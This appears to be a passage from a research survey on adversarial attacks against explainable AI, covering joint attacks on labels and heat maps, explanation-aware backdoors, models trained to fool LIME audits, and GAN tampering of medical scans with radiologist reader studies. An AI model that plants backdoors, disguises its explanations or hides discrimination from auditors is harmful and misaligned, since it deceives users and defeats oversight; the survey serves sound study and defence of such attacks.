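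The search on the target scores only the answer, not the heat map. It relies on the map from the substitute network carrying over, which mostly happened in these tests, with a reported similarity above 80%. But the attacker needs an explanation method to run the joint attack on the substitute, and presumably has to guess which one the target uses. Control over one type of map rarely extends to another, so a wrong guess could produce a map that doesn't fit.

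Written explanations are easier for an outsider to work with if the system displays them. *Black-box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations* (Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, 2023) attacks a model that names the activity in a photograph and justifies its answer in a sentence. The attacks use only the model's final output. They alter the colours of whole regions or apply photo filters, without limiting how much each pixel can change. Some versions leave people's skin unaltered so the picture still looks natural.

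The researchers used a computed similarity score from 0 to 1 to decide whether two explanations meant the same thing. They set the cut-off at 0.85 after eleven people had rated pairs of sentences. They then attacked 1,829 photographs whose activity the model had named correctly. The most successful version changed the predicted activity and kept a similar explanation for 64.62% of them. Keeping the predicted activity and changing the explanation was easier, with a success rate of up to 77.53%.

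The explanation did not depend closely on the answer even before the attack targeted both. When the researchers changed only the activity and ignored the explanation, about a third of the successful images kept a similar explanation. A user might still not believe the result, because the old explanation may not support the new activity. The researchers also left it to future work to ask people whether the recoloured photographs looked realistic.

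### One change for a whole class

An attacker who wants to deceive a system many times may prefer to prepare a single change in advance and reuse it. In *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) computed noise patterns that work on most pictures of one class. With one such pattern, the model labels a dog "goose" while the heat map stays on the dog. Their attack, SingleADV, combines a prediction loss and an explanation loss, as ADV² does, and is also designed to leave pictures of other classes correctly labeled.

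In its main version, SingleADV needs full access to the model. It worked on an average of 74% of new pictures across four networks and three explanation methods. However, with its pattern added, the networks also misclassified about 33% of pictures from other classes. This hardly matters to an attacker who can choose which pictures to alter. But if the pattern reaches every picture, such as through a compromised camera, users would see many unrelated mistakes and might become suspicious.

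The researchers also tried the attack on a scene-recognition model from a phone app without using its weights. They trained two substitute networks to imitate the app's answers and used those to compute the attack patterns. The patterns fooled the app's model about 30% and 50% of the time. The app showed no explanations, so the researchers tested the heat maps separately on a ResNet-50 network that they treated as unknown. The pattern fooled this network about 60% of the time, and the heat maps overlapped the originals by more than 0.6.

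### Building the attack into the model

Someone who controls a model's training can do all the difficult work beforehand. In 2023, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, took a trained image classifier and continued its training on a mixture of normal pictures and pictures with a trigger, such as a small white square with a black border. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, they minimised

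$$L(x, y; \theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{CE}}(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\, \operatorname{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta), r_x\big).$$

The term $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures the error in the answer, and $\operatorname{dsim}$ measures how much the explanation, $h$, differs from the one the attacker wants for this picture, $r_x$. The structure is similar to that of ADV², but the attacker adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, instead of the pixels. Normal pictures keep their correct labels and original explanations during this training, so the model appears to work as before.

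Noppel and colleagues could make the trigger change only the explanation, or change the answer and point the explanation somewhere else. In their "full disguise" version, the trigger changes the answer but the explanation looks as it would without the trigger. They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When an attack was meant to produce a wrong answer, the trigger did so for at least 99% of the pictures. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 91–92%, close to the original 91.9%.

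A heat map often reveals a conventional backdoor by highlighting its trigger, and some automated defences depend on this. One of them, Februus, cuts out the highlighted region and fills the gap with plausible content. It reduced the success rate of a conventional backdoor from 100% to about 6%, but full disguise still worked on more than 99% of pictures. A person might do better than the software, since the trigger is a clearly visible white square covering 1.6% of the picture.

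Full disguise, which leaves the explanation unchanged, does not suit every task. Noppel and colleagues also put a backdoor into a classifier that detects Android malware. If the answer changed to "harmless" while the explanation still listed malicious features, an analyst would notice the contradiction, so the researchers made the explanation highlight harmless features instead.

A dishonest developer can also deceive an auditor who uses an explanation method that only queries the model. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of an input and records how the answer changes. These copies often look unlike real data, so the developer can train a model to treat them differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how Slack and colleagues used this to build a model that discriminated on real cases while LIME's explanations showed no discrimination. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger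 (2024) have since developed further attacks on such methods in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*.

### Recent attacks on transformers and vision-language models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and calculate how strongly each patch should influence the others. Attackers can manipulate their explanations too. The attack in *eXIAA* (2025) changed the heat maps of a vision transformer and an older convolutional network, and in most settings the model's confidence in its answer moved by less than 5% on average. The attacker uses the model's scores to choose images from the runner-up class, then builds the change from those images. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes a similar attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. That attack requires partial knowledge of the system.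 Neither is a joint attack, because both leave the answer unchanged.

Qian (2026) attacked the answer and the explanation together in *JECA^2*. The main target was SIDA, a vision-language model that checks photographs for signs of editing. It gives a verdict, marks the edited region and explains the verdict in writing. An attacker with a doctored photograph would want the verdict "real" and a text that supports it. Ordinary attacks can change the verdict, but the text may still mention artefacts along a boundary, which gives a reviewer a reason to look again.

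Qian's attack changes pixel values by up to 8 out of 255 and shifts the model's Grad-CAM map away from the edited region towards an untouched part of the background. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model but could change only the picture, the attack succeeded on 80.3% of the doctored photographs that SIDA had originally detected. A stronger version, which also alters the prompt embedding (the numbers into which the model converts its written instruction), succeeded on 87.2%. Someone who can only upload a picture cannot alter the embedding, so the attacker would need to be an insider or to have compromised the software that prepares the prompt.

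Qian had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how well the text supported the false verdict. The stronger version of the attack scored 4.15 on average, while PGD on the picture alone scored 2.31. Qian attributes much of the improvement to the altered prompt. An attacker who can change only the picture may therefore often get the verdict they want without text that supports it. As in the ADV² tests, no human users judged the explanations.

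With full access, the attack worked about equally well on different network designs, succeeding more than 85% of the time on standard vision transformers and 83.4% of the time on a modern convolutional network. It worked much less often without access. Pictures made to deceive SIDA also deceived another forensic model in 38.5% of cases, but deceived GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro in only 12% to 18%. Random noise of the same strength worked in 2.7% of cases. Developers have long since replaced those three models, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

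None of these recent experiments used medical images, so the medical evidence for joint attacks still comes from the 2018 skin-lesion test and the chest X-ray experiments by Vadillo and colleagues.

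## How the attack is fitted to what the user knows

A joint attack lets the attacker choose both the label and the explanation, but the right choice depends on what the user knows. For example, a heat map that reassures a patient may look absurd to a radiologist. In their 2021 framework, Vadillo and colleagues distinguish four levels of expertise and describe what an attack needs at each.

### What each level of expertise demands

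A user with no expertise can't judge a model's answer or the reason given for it. Vadillo and colleagues expect such a user to miss any attack, so they think systems for these users need the most protection. That expectation is probably too strong, because even a user with no expertise might question a heat map that highlights an area outside the patient's body in a medical scan. Their examples are banking and malware detection, where the criteria are secret or unknown. Someone whose bank refuses a loan may understand finance well, but can't check the refusal if the bank hides its criteria.

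A user with medium expertise cannot classify the input alone but knows roughly what the evidence looks like, and expects the model to clarify the rest. The explanation has to fit the visible features of the input, the stated class, or both. Someone who can find a dark spot on skin but cannot diagnose it would distrust a heat map on the clear skin beside it, but would accept one on the spot whether the label was "benign" or "malignant".

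When a user has partial expertise, the attacker only has to avoid mistakes that the user could recognise. Suppose the user can recognise a dog but cannot name any breed. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds among its 1,000 labels, so the attacker can choose from 119 wrong breeds that the user cannot rule out, as long as the heat map stays on the dog.

Experts are the hardest to deceive. Vadillo and colleagues write that a user with high expertise will "by definition" notice a wrong answer or explanation. The attacker therefore needs a truly ambiguous case, one where a competent person could defend the wrong answer. The 2021 paper calls this the only way to convince an expert of a wrong prediction, but in the 2025 survey Vadillo and colleagues say only that it can work.

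The softer wording is better because the original claim, that an attacker needs ambiguity, is true only of an expert who never makes mistakes. Real radiologists overlook tumours and sometimes accept wrong advice, so an attacker can fool them even when the case is not ambiguous. The framework allows for this elsewhere, since human error confirmation depends on an expert who has misjudged the case.

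In some tasks the explanation matters more than the prediction. An engineer who learns that a machine will soon fail also needs to know which part to replace. An attacker can leave the correct prediction unchanged but make the explanation point to the wrong part. Being able to predict failures doesn't protect the engineer from this attack, because the prediction is right. The engineer would need to diagnose the cause independently, but may be using the model for that very diagnosis.

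### The same X-ray for different viewers

A Covid-19 X-ray altered by Vadillo and colleagues illustrates how much an attack's effect depends on the viewer. They produced five versions, four of them with the false label "normal". The table omits the version that marks almost everything except the lungs. For the other four, it lists the reactions expected under the framework, which nobody has measured.

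| Label and heat map | Knows nothing about X-rays | Can find the lungs but not diagnose | Can diagnose the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal", map strays to the centre and right edge (ordinary attack) | Probably accepts it | Wonders why the map misses most of the lungs | Rejects the label and the map |
| "Normal", original map kept | Accepts it | Accepts it, since the map marks the lungs | Agrees with the marked areas but sees disease in them |
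| "Normal", both lungs marked evenly | Accepts it | Accepts it, since the model seems to have checked everything | Rejects the label, but finds no particular spot to dispute |
| "Covid-19", left half of the map missing | Accepts it | May assume that only one side is affected | Accepts the label and may notice the omission |

If these reactions are right, controlling the heat map helps an attacker most when the user is the person in the middle column. This is because someone who knows nothing about X-rays might accept even the stray map, and a radiologist can reject every "normal" label without looking at any map.

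The even map suits the label "normal" better than "Covid-19" because a disease has to be somewhere, whereas no single spot can prove that a patient is healthy. The colours would be the same under either label, but the viewer interprets them according to the label, which the attacker also controls.

The model's original heat map may have been incomplete from the beginning. In a note to the 2025 survey, Vadillo and colleagues say that they have no expertise in reading chest X-rays, and the dataset contains no reference heat maps, so they assumed that the original map was reasonable.

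### Finding an answer that an expert could defend

The photographs from ImageNet show two sources of ambiguity: classes that look alike, and pictures that contain more than one object.

For look-alike classes, Vadillo and colleagues used the picture of the large white Great Pyrenees. They made the network label it "Kuvasz", "white wolf" and "Labrador retriever" in turn, each time keeping the original heat map on the animal. The map fits all three labels, but they are not equally believable. Many dog owners could not tell a Great Pyrenees from a Kuvasz, but most would know that a Labrador has a short coat. Vadillo and colleagues sensibly present these as attacks on people with medium or partial expertise, since a breeder might reject all three labels.

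People accept look-alike labels even when no attacker is involved. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that users most often got wrong when they checked a model's answers. With one model, 21 users failed to reject "Western gull" for a California gull, and with another, 17 failed to reject "common tern" for a Forster's tern. The list covers only pictures on which fewer than a quarter of users were right, so it shows which species people confuse but not how often. An attacker could use such a list to choose target labels.

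Vadillo and colleagues illustrate the second kind of ambiguity with the photograph of a curly-coated retriever and a suit. The network had given the two labels similar scores before the attack. The researchers outlined the suit with a separate program and used the outline as the heat map's target. They also made the network output the label "Irish water spaniel", another curly-coated breed, with the heat map on the dog.

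They class this photograph as suitable for deceiving users with high expertise. The attack works because ImageNet allows only one correct label per picture, so "suit" is wrong according to the dataset even though the photograph does show a suit. A user who accepts the label has seen the picture correctly but let the attacker choose which object matters. The same attack could do more harm on a medical scan that shows both a harmless cyst and a tumour. If the model reported the cyst and the heat map marked it, a busy doctor might agree with both and look less carefully for the tumour.

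The attacker needs a suitable input. A fraudster who can choose which pictures to submit can select ambiguous ones, but someone who wants to hide one patient's disease has to work with that patient's scan, which may not be ambiguous.

### Attack design for different types of explanation

When the explanation is a heat map, the attacker should make it highlight parts of the input that people can see, recognise and consider relevant. According to the 2025 survey, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label can highlight the region that supports it, while one who would accept any wrong label can spread the colour over several regions.

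The reasons in a rule or counterfactual are explicit, so the attacker has to choose ones that the user will find acceptable. An attacker might pair a model that predicts reoffending on unethical grounds with a rule that lists only neutral ones. An attacker can also give a loan applicant a false counterfactual that suggests changing something that doesn't affect the decision.

Prototype explanations are convincing when the user recognises features of the displayed examples in the input. Vadillo and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of a Labrador that the network was made to label "Doberman". The system justifies its label with the three Doberman pictures from the training data that are closest to the input. The researchers first chose the three pictures that they wanted the system to display, then added this explanation loss to the prediction loss:

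$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x^p \in P_t} \lVert r(x) - r(x^p) \rVert_2 .$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of $k$ chosen pictures, in this case three, and $r(x)$ is the network's representation of the picture $x$, taken from its last convolutional layer. Lowering the loss moves the altered photograph closer to the chosen pictures but not away from other Dobermans, so the attacker still has to check that the system displays the right three.

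The chosen pictures belong to the Doberman class but also show a dog that resembles the Labrador. The system presents these pictures as Dobermans, and a user who doesn't know what a Doberman looks like sees in them a dog like the one in the photograph. A user who does know would reject the label immediately, so this is another attack on people with medium or partial expertise. It also requires training pictures that contain both kinds of dog.

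The survey suggests that such attacks are easier when the prototypes are parts of objects, because a wing or a patch of colour can belong to many classes. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how meaningful such matches are. They took networks that identify 200 bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of bird photographs, and replaced the stored parts with the most similar parts of car photographs. After some further training, the best network still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when it used bird parts. For one bird, the most important match was between its eye and a car headlight.

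Anyone would notice cars among the examples in an explanation, but Baniecki and Biecek also tried photographs of 13 bird species that were not in the dataset. With these, the best network was 85.6% accurate. A birdwatcher might see that the examples show the wrong species, but most other people would just see similar birds. This manipulation requires access to the model, and it changes the explanation while leaving most answers correct.

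In the same paper, they put backdoors into prototype networks that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small patch in a corner of the picture changed the answer about 85% of the time. In one version the explanation stayed close to the original, and in another it changed to draw attention away from the patch. A user might also ask why the model did not choose the other class, and the explanation for that class could expose the patch, so the researchers trained the network to control both explanations. They did not test any of this on people.

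Users may welcome the type of explanation that makes such an attack possible. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people who used a bird-identification app preferred prototypes to three other types of explanation, partly because the prototypes marked the relevant parts of their own photograph. However, they found some examples ambiguous or uninformative. One participant objected that feet distinguish very few species, which someone would need some knowledge of birds to notice.

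### Do people respond as the framework predicts?

Vadillo and colleagues did not measure how many people accepted their altered images. The closest test is an earlier one by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 online participants a picture with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map or the three nearest training pictures from the predicted class. Half judged a wide range of animals and objects from ImageNet, and the others judged dog breeds.

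A third of the test pictures were adversarial examples made with PGD. The table shows how often participants correctly rejected a wrong label. The figures for attacked pictures are approximate, calculated from the averages that Nguyen and colleagues report.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet, network's own mistakes | ImageNet, attacked | Dog breeds, network's own mistakes | Dog breeds, attacked |
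|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 61% | 71% | 42% | 68% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 59% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Confidence and three nearest examples | 63% | 75% | 33% | 58% |

These results support the main idea of the framework. Examples helped people a little when the differences were easy to see, such as the blue and orange pattern of a lorikeet. With dog breeds, the same type of explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong label, because the examples often showed a breed that looked almost identical. The attacker had not tried to control the explanation, so a joint attack on the prediction and the explanation might be more effective.

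The results also show that non-experts can often spot a wrong prediction. Most participants were not dog experts, yet they rejected more than half of the wrong breeds predicted for attacked pictures. Each question began with a short definition of the predicted class and three sample pictures, and without that help they would probably have done worse.

The network's own mistakes were more convincing than the attacks. One likely reason is that a network's natural mistakes tend to involve classes that look alike, while this attack's labels were not chosen to be believable. Participants may also have noticed the noise, which could change pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. If the first reason is correct, an attacker gains a lot by choosing a believable wrong label.

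Confidence may matter as much as the explanation, but the 2025 survey leaves it for future work. Among participants in the dog-breed task who saw only the confidence score, 67% rejected the network's own mistakes when its confidence was below 30%, but only 26% did so when it was 80% or more. This difference may be partly because confident mistakes involve harder pictures. Still, attackers can often raise the confidence too, as the ADV² attack did for its false labels.

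Expertise was hard to measure. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. For dogs, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar breeds differed by about two percentage points at most, and with some explanations people did slightly worse on breeds they said they knew. Someone can know what a Kuvasz is and still be unable to tell it from a Great Pyrenees.

Familiarity with AI made little difference either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. Researchers who saw the nearest examples were right 77% of the time, against 76% for the public, and those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time, against 73%. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results show no sign that understanding the explanation method helped.

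Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, isolated domain expertise more cleanly by testing the same 96 English speakers on two sets of handwritten numerals, one in familiar digits and the other in Kannada, an Indian script. For each script, participants judged 12 correct and 9 incorrect labels, each explained with three similar examples. The researchers matched the two sets for visual similarity and showed participants a typical version of every numeral beforehand. People took longer with the Kannada numerals and found it harder to tell right labels from wrong ones. The same person can therefore be an expert and a novice within one session, and an attacker would have to know which applies in each case. Ford and Keane used only the network's natural mistakes, so they did not measure how well an attack would exploit the difference.

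### Learning from users' decisions

An attacker can learn what persuades users by studying their past decisions, instead of guessing what they know. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) recruited people online for four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic language in text. Each task had between 42 and 80 participants, who each made 15 decisions after seeing an AI recommendation and an explanation. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network, $H$, to predict a person's decision from the case $x$, the AI's recommendation $y^m$ and the explanation. It predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly.

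For each new case, they searched for the explanation $e'$ most likely to produce the decision they wanted, $\hat{y}$:

$$\min_{e'} \; \ell\big(H(x, y^m, e'), \hat{y}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = \operatorname{sign}(y^m).$$

The explanation gives each feature, such as age or occupation, a positive or negative contribution $e'_i$. The condition requires these contributions to add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation, so the explanation is consistent with it. The explanation need not reflect how the AI reached that recommendation. The search starts from random numbers and needs no access to the AI model, but the attacker must control what the user sees.

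Li and Yin used this method to push new participants towards unfair decisions, such as predicting high incomes for men and low ones for women. In three of the four tasks, decisions were significantly less fair than with standard explanations on one of two measures. In the toxicity task, the effect was only marginal. Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as other participants rated the standard ones, but each person saw only one type and so could not compare the two.

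Li and Yin's attack changes the explanation but leaves the input and the AI's answer the same, so it is not an adversarial example. It shows that an attacker can fit an explanation to users without first defining their level of expertise. Li and Yin trained one model per task for a general online population and did not compare experts with novices. A model trained on radiologists' decisions might reveal different weaknesses, but an attacker would first need a record of those decisions. Li and Yin therefore recommend that organisations protect data on how people respond to AI advice.

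## Altered images that experts also fail to recognise

Adding imperceptible noise to an X-ray leaves the signs of disease in place, so a radiologist can still find them and reject the label "normal". Content tampering changes the signs themselves by erasing a tumour or adding a fake one. A radiologist may then read the image competently and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

Tampering with an image can mislead the model and the expert in the same way. The result resembles human error confirmation, except that the attacker does not have to wait for the doctor to make a mistake. The attacker also has less need to control the explanation. If an inserted tumour makes the model report cancer, an ordinary heat map will probably mark that tumour, so the explanation will fit the prediction without a joint attack.

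Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, expect radiologists to catch noise attacks easily, and to notice a completely different image because they can consult the patient's history and earlier scans. A small edit is harder to catch because it leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

### Small perturbations that influence people

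Some subtle perturbations also affect human viewers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used perturbations that worked on many vision models at once, with the models matched to the early stages of human vision. These perturbations influenced how people classified images under time pressure. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found an effect on people, though a viewer might dismiss such a perturbation as a harmless flaw in the image.

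This kind of influence shifts how often people choose an answer. For example, a perturbation might raise how often viewers call an unclear picture a cat from 50% to 55%. Researchers can detect that shift with enough trials, but the perturbation may have changed only one answer in 20. An attacker who needs a particular radiologist to miss a particular tumour would gain very little from it.

Other experiments suggest that the alterations that deceive a network mostly don't mislead people. In the 2020 paper *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the answer options. People seldom chose the network's label, even when several networks had confidently agreed on it. None of these experiments used medical scans, so an alteration might still change a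 radiologist's judgement in a borderline case.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to tamper with mammograms. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network, which classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic. One generator was trained to make healthy mammograms look cancerous, and another to make cancerous ones look healthy.

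The researchers gave the altered images to a classifier they had trained to detect breast cancer. On the original images, it had correctly identified 44 of 74 cancers and 319 of 364 cancer-free cases. Altering the images reversed its diagnosis for 42 of those 44 cancers and 209 of those 319 cancer-free cases, or 69.1% of the cases it had got right.

These answers are wrong about the patients, though they arguably describe the altered images correctly. Zhou and colleagues also scored the classifier against what each altered image was meant to show, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a random cancer image a higher score than a random cancer-free one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 on altered images and 0.82 on real ones. A more accurate classifier would therefore offer little protection, because it would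 also base its answers on the altered evidence.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Next they studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally they judged 440 new images. The table gives the share of each type that they recognised.

| Years of experience | Altered images, before training | Altered images, after training | Real images, before training | Real images, after training |
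|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The abstract's range of 29% to 71% covers only the altered images before training. When real images are included, the radiologists were right 53% to 82% of the time. The most experienced radiologist caught the fewest altered images, and the one with seven years of experience caught the most. More time didn't help either. The best reader spent about 7 seconds on each image, while the least experienced spent about 19 seconds.

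Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but accepted 16 points fewer of the real ones, so training seems to have made this reader more suspicious of all images rather than better at telling them apart. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such training suits experienced readers better. But the radiologist with seven years was already the best and stayed at the same level, so the evidence that training harms less experienced readers comes from one person with less than a year of experience.

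False alarms would be a serious problem in a hospital, where nearly every image is real. The best reader in this study rejected about 6% of real images before training and missed 29% of altered ones. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, even this reader would raise about 60 false alarms for every altered image. Suspicion alone can also lead radiologists to reject real images. In an earlier session, the radiologists judged 100 real images without knowing whether any were fake, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of them.

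Zhou and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so these results do not show how often the tampering would have caused a misdiagnosis. A radiologist who fails to notice that someone has removed a tumour from an image may still see other signs of cancer.

### Lung scans with tumours added or removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) did ask for diagnoses. They altered lung CT scans, which are three-dimensional and so offer more evidence than an X-ray. Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide the resulting blur and puts the cube back. They trained one GAN on large nodules, which are often cancerous, and another on tiny benign ones.

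Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. Thirty contained added tumours, 30 had had their tumours removed, and 20 were untouched. With three radiologists, each group of 30 scans produced 90 diagnoses:

- When the software had added tumours to a healthy scan, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 cases.
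- When it had removed the tumours, they found no cancer in 81 of 90 cases. Mirsky and colleagues give higher success rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, apparently because they also counted individual nodules.
- On the untouched scans, the radiologists were right in 59 of 60 cases.

The radiologists' competence at the task therefore led them to the wrong answer. They agreed that about a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and more experienced radiologists gave higher malignancy ratings. Afterwards, only one reported anything odd, some noise near where one tumour had been removed from an image.

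Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the tampering in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 95.8% to 90% for removed ones. (The paper's introduction gives lower figures after the warning, 60% and 87%.) One likely reason is that a radiologist can closely examine a suspicious tumour but doesn't know where to look for a removed one. The radiologists also mistook many real findings for fakes and had little confidence in their decisions, so in practice they might not have reported their suspicions.

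Detection also depends on the quality of the forgery. When the researchers pasted saved images of tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise pattern.

To tamper with a scan's content, an attacker needs access to the scan before the doctor sees it. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested its radiology network and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner to the archive. The hospital did not effectively encrypt this traffic, and the supplier of its archive software said encryption was not common practice.

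Finlayson and colleagues focus on deceiving insurers, but Mirsky and colleagues also suggest reasons to mislead the treating doctor. An attacker might cause a false cancer diagnosis so that a political candidate withdraws from an election. Criminals might alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones.

The 2019 study had only three radiologists, and image generators have improved since. For *MieDB-100k* (2026), a dataset for training medical image editors, researchers used a newer generator to fill in healthy tissue and showed 100 of the resulting images beside real healthy ones. Three medical experts rated between 77% and 86% of the pairs as equal in quality and recognised the generated image in only 8% to 15%. The experts may sometimes have answered "same" despite a weak but correct suspicion.

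### Specialists who see through an edit without noticing it

Specialists can still reach the right diagnosis after someone has erased a lesion. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist with eight years of practice and a gastroenterologist with 20 years judged whether each image showed the disease and whether someone had edited it. Some of the images were untouched, and in others one of two general-purpose editing tools had filled in the lesion.

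The radiologist still reported disease in 13 of 29 images edited with one tool and 16 of 26 edited with the other, compared with 5 of 29 untouched images without a lesion. The gastroenterologist, who judged colonoscopy images, reported it in 3 of 7 and 1 of 10. Neither recognised edited images well (AUCs of 0.64 and 0.68). The radiologist therefore often diagnosed the patient correctly without being able to tell reliably that the image was altered.

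An erasure may leave part of the lesion, or secondary signs elsewhere in the image, which would explain this result. Gurram and colleagues erased lesions automatically to test AI models, not to deceive doctors. Mirsky and colleagues' tampering may have been more successful because they used a network trained on lung scans and removed every nodule. The 2026 results are also interim, and those for the radiology images come from a single reader.

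The tampering did not always deceive AI models either. Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, still reported the finding in 41% to 62% of 219 images with an erased lesion. In the 20 images where a specialist had not reported the finding, the models still reported it 43% of the time on average. A model could therefore be right about the patient when it contradicts a doctor misled by the tampering.

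However, a doctor would have little reason to trust that contradiction, because the same models reported a finding in 9% to 31% of unaltered images without a lesion. Some of their correct answers may therefore reflect a tendency to report findings even when no lesion is present. None of the models reported a finding when the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one, so their answers did not depend on the question alone.

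### Does experience help?

Most recent reader studies use X-rays or scans generated entirely by AI, rather than real patients' scans that have been edited. But they include more radiologists, so they give better evidence about whether experience helps in detecting fakes.

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 154 X-rays to 17 radiologists from six countries. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had generated half of the images. The radiologists first assessed image quality and made diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. Only seven of the 17 noticed that some images were AI-generated, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Once the radiologists knew that some images were generated, they told them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, according to the Radiological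 Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated X-rays, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in an urgent-care journal. For a generated X-ray, a "correct" diagnosis presumably names the condition the image was meant to show, which is what a fraudster submitting a fake fracture wants. Radiologists can therefore score high on diagnostic accuracy and still be completely deceived about whether the fracture exists.

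The radiologists' experience ranged from 0 to 40 years and did not correlate with how well they recognised fakes. Specialists in bones and muscles did better than others, presumably because they know best what real bones and fractures look like. Tordjman describes the generated images as too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

A larger study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams supports the same conclusion. They asked 182 radiologists to judge 20 generated and 10 real images, according to *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI made a detectable difference. Radiologists with a relevant specialty were right slightly more often than the others (80.7%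 against 76.9%).

Experience may matter more when the forgery starts from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two commercial image generators to produce chest X-rays showing disease, either from a written description alone or by altering a normal X-ray. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the X-rays made from a description as fake, but only 34.0% of the altered ones. They also mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes.

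The radiologist with four years of experience missed 88% of the X-rays made from a normal one, while those with 13, 16 and 20 years missed 49%, 70% and 57%. The least experienced reader did worst, but among the other three, results did not improve with experience. Four people are too few to separate the effect of experience from individual differences.

These studies suggest that radiologists learn little about recognising forgeries from additional years of diagnosing patients, perhaps because they rarely find out afterwards that an image was fake. The studies do not show that domain expertise is useless, because they compare radiologists with one another and not with people who cannot read X-rays.

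A comparison image can help more. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the altered X-rays they had missed, this time beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Doctors don't normally have a matching image they know is real, although an earlier scan of the same patient might work similarly. Without one, they depend on measures such as digital signatures to show that nobody has changed the image since the scanner produced it.

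## How experts and non-experts respond to wrong AI advice

An attack on an explainable system succeeds only if the model gives a wrong answer and the person reading it accepts it. None of the studies in this section involved an attacker. In most, the researchers planted the errors by writing wrong advice or replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In one, they trained models to be biased. The results therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, but they do not test a full attack.

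The main experiments date from 2020 to 2024. They often simulated the AI, so their age matters less than it would in a test of AI models. But many more people use AI now, and they may trust it differently.

### Trust and discrimination

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Automation bias leads to overreliance when the recommendation is wrong. A low rate of overreliance does not by itself show that someone uses a system well, because a user who rejected all advice would avoid overreliance but gain nothing from correct advice.

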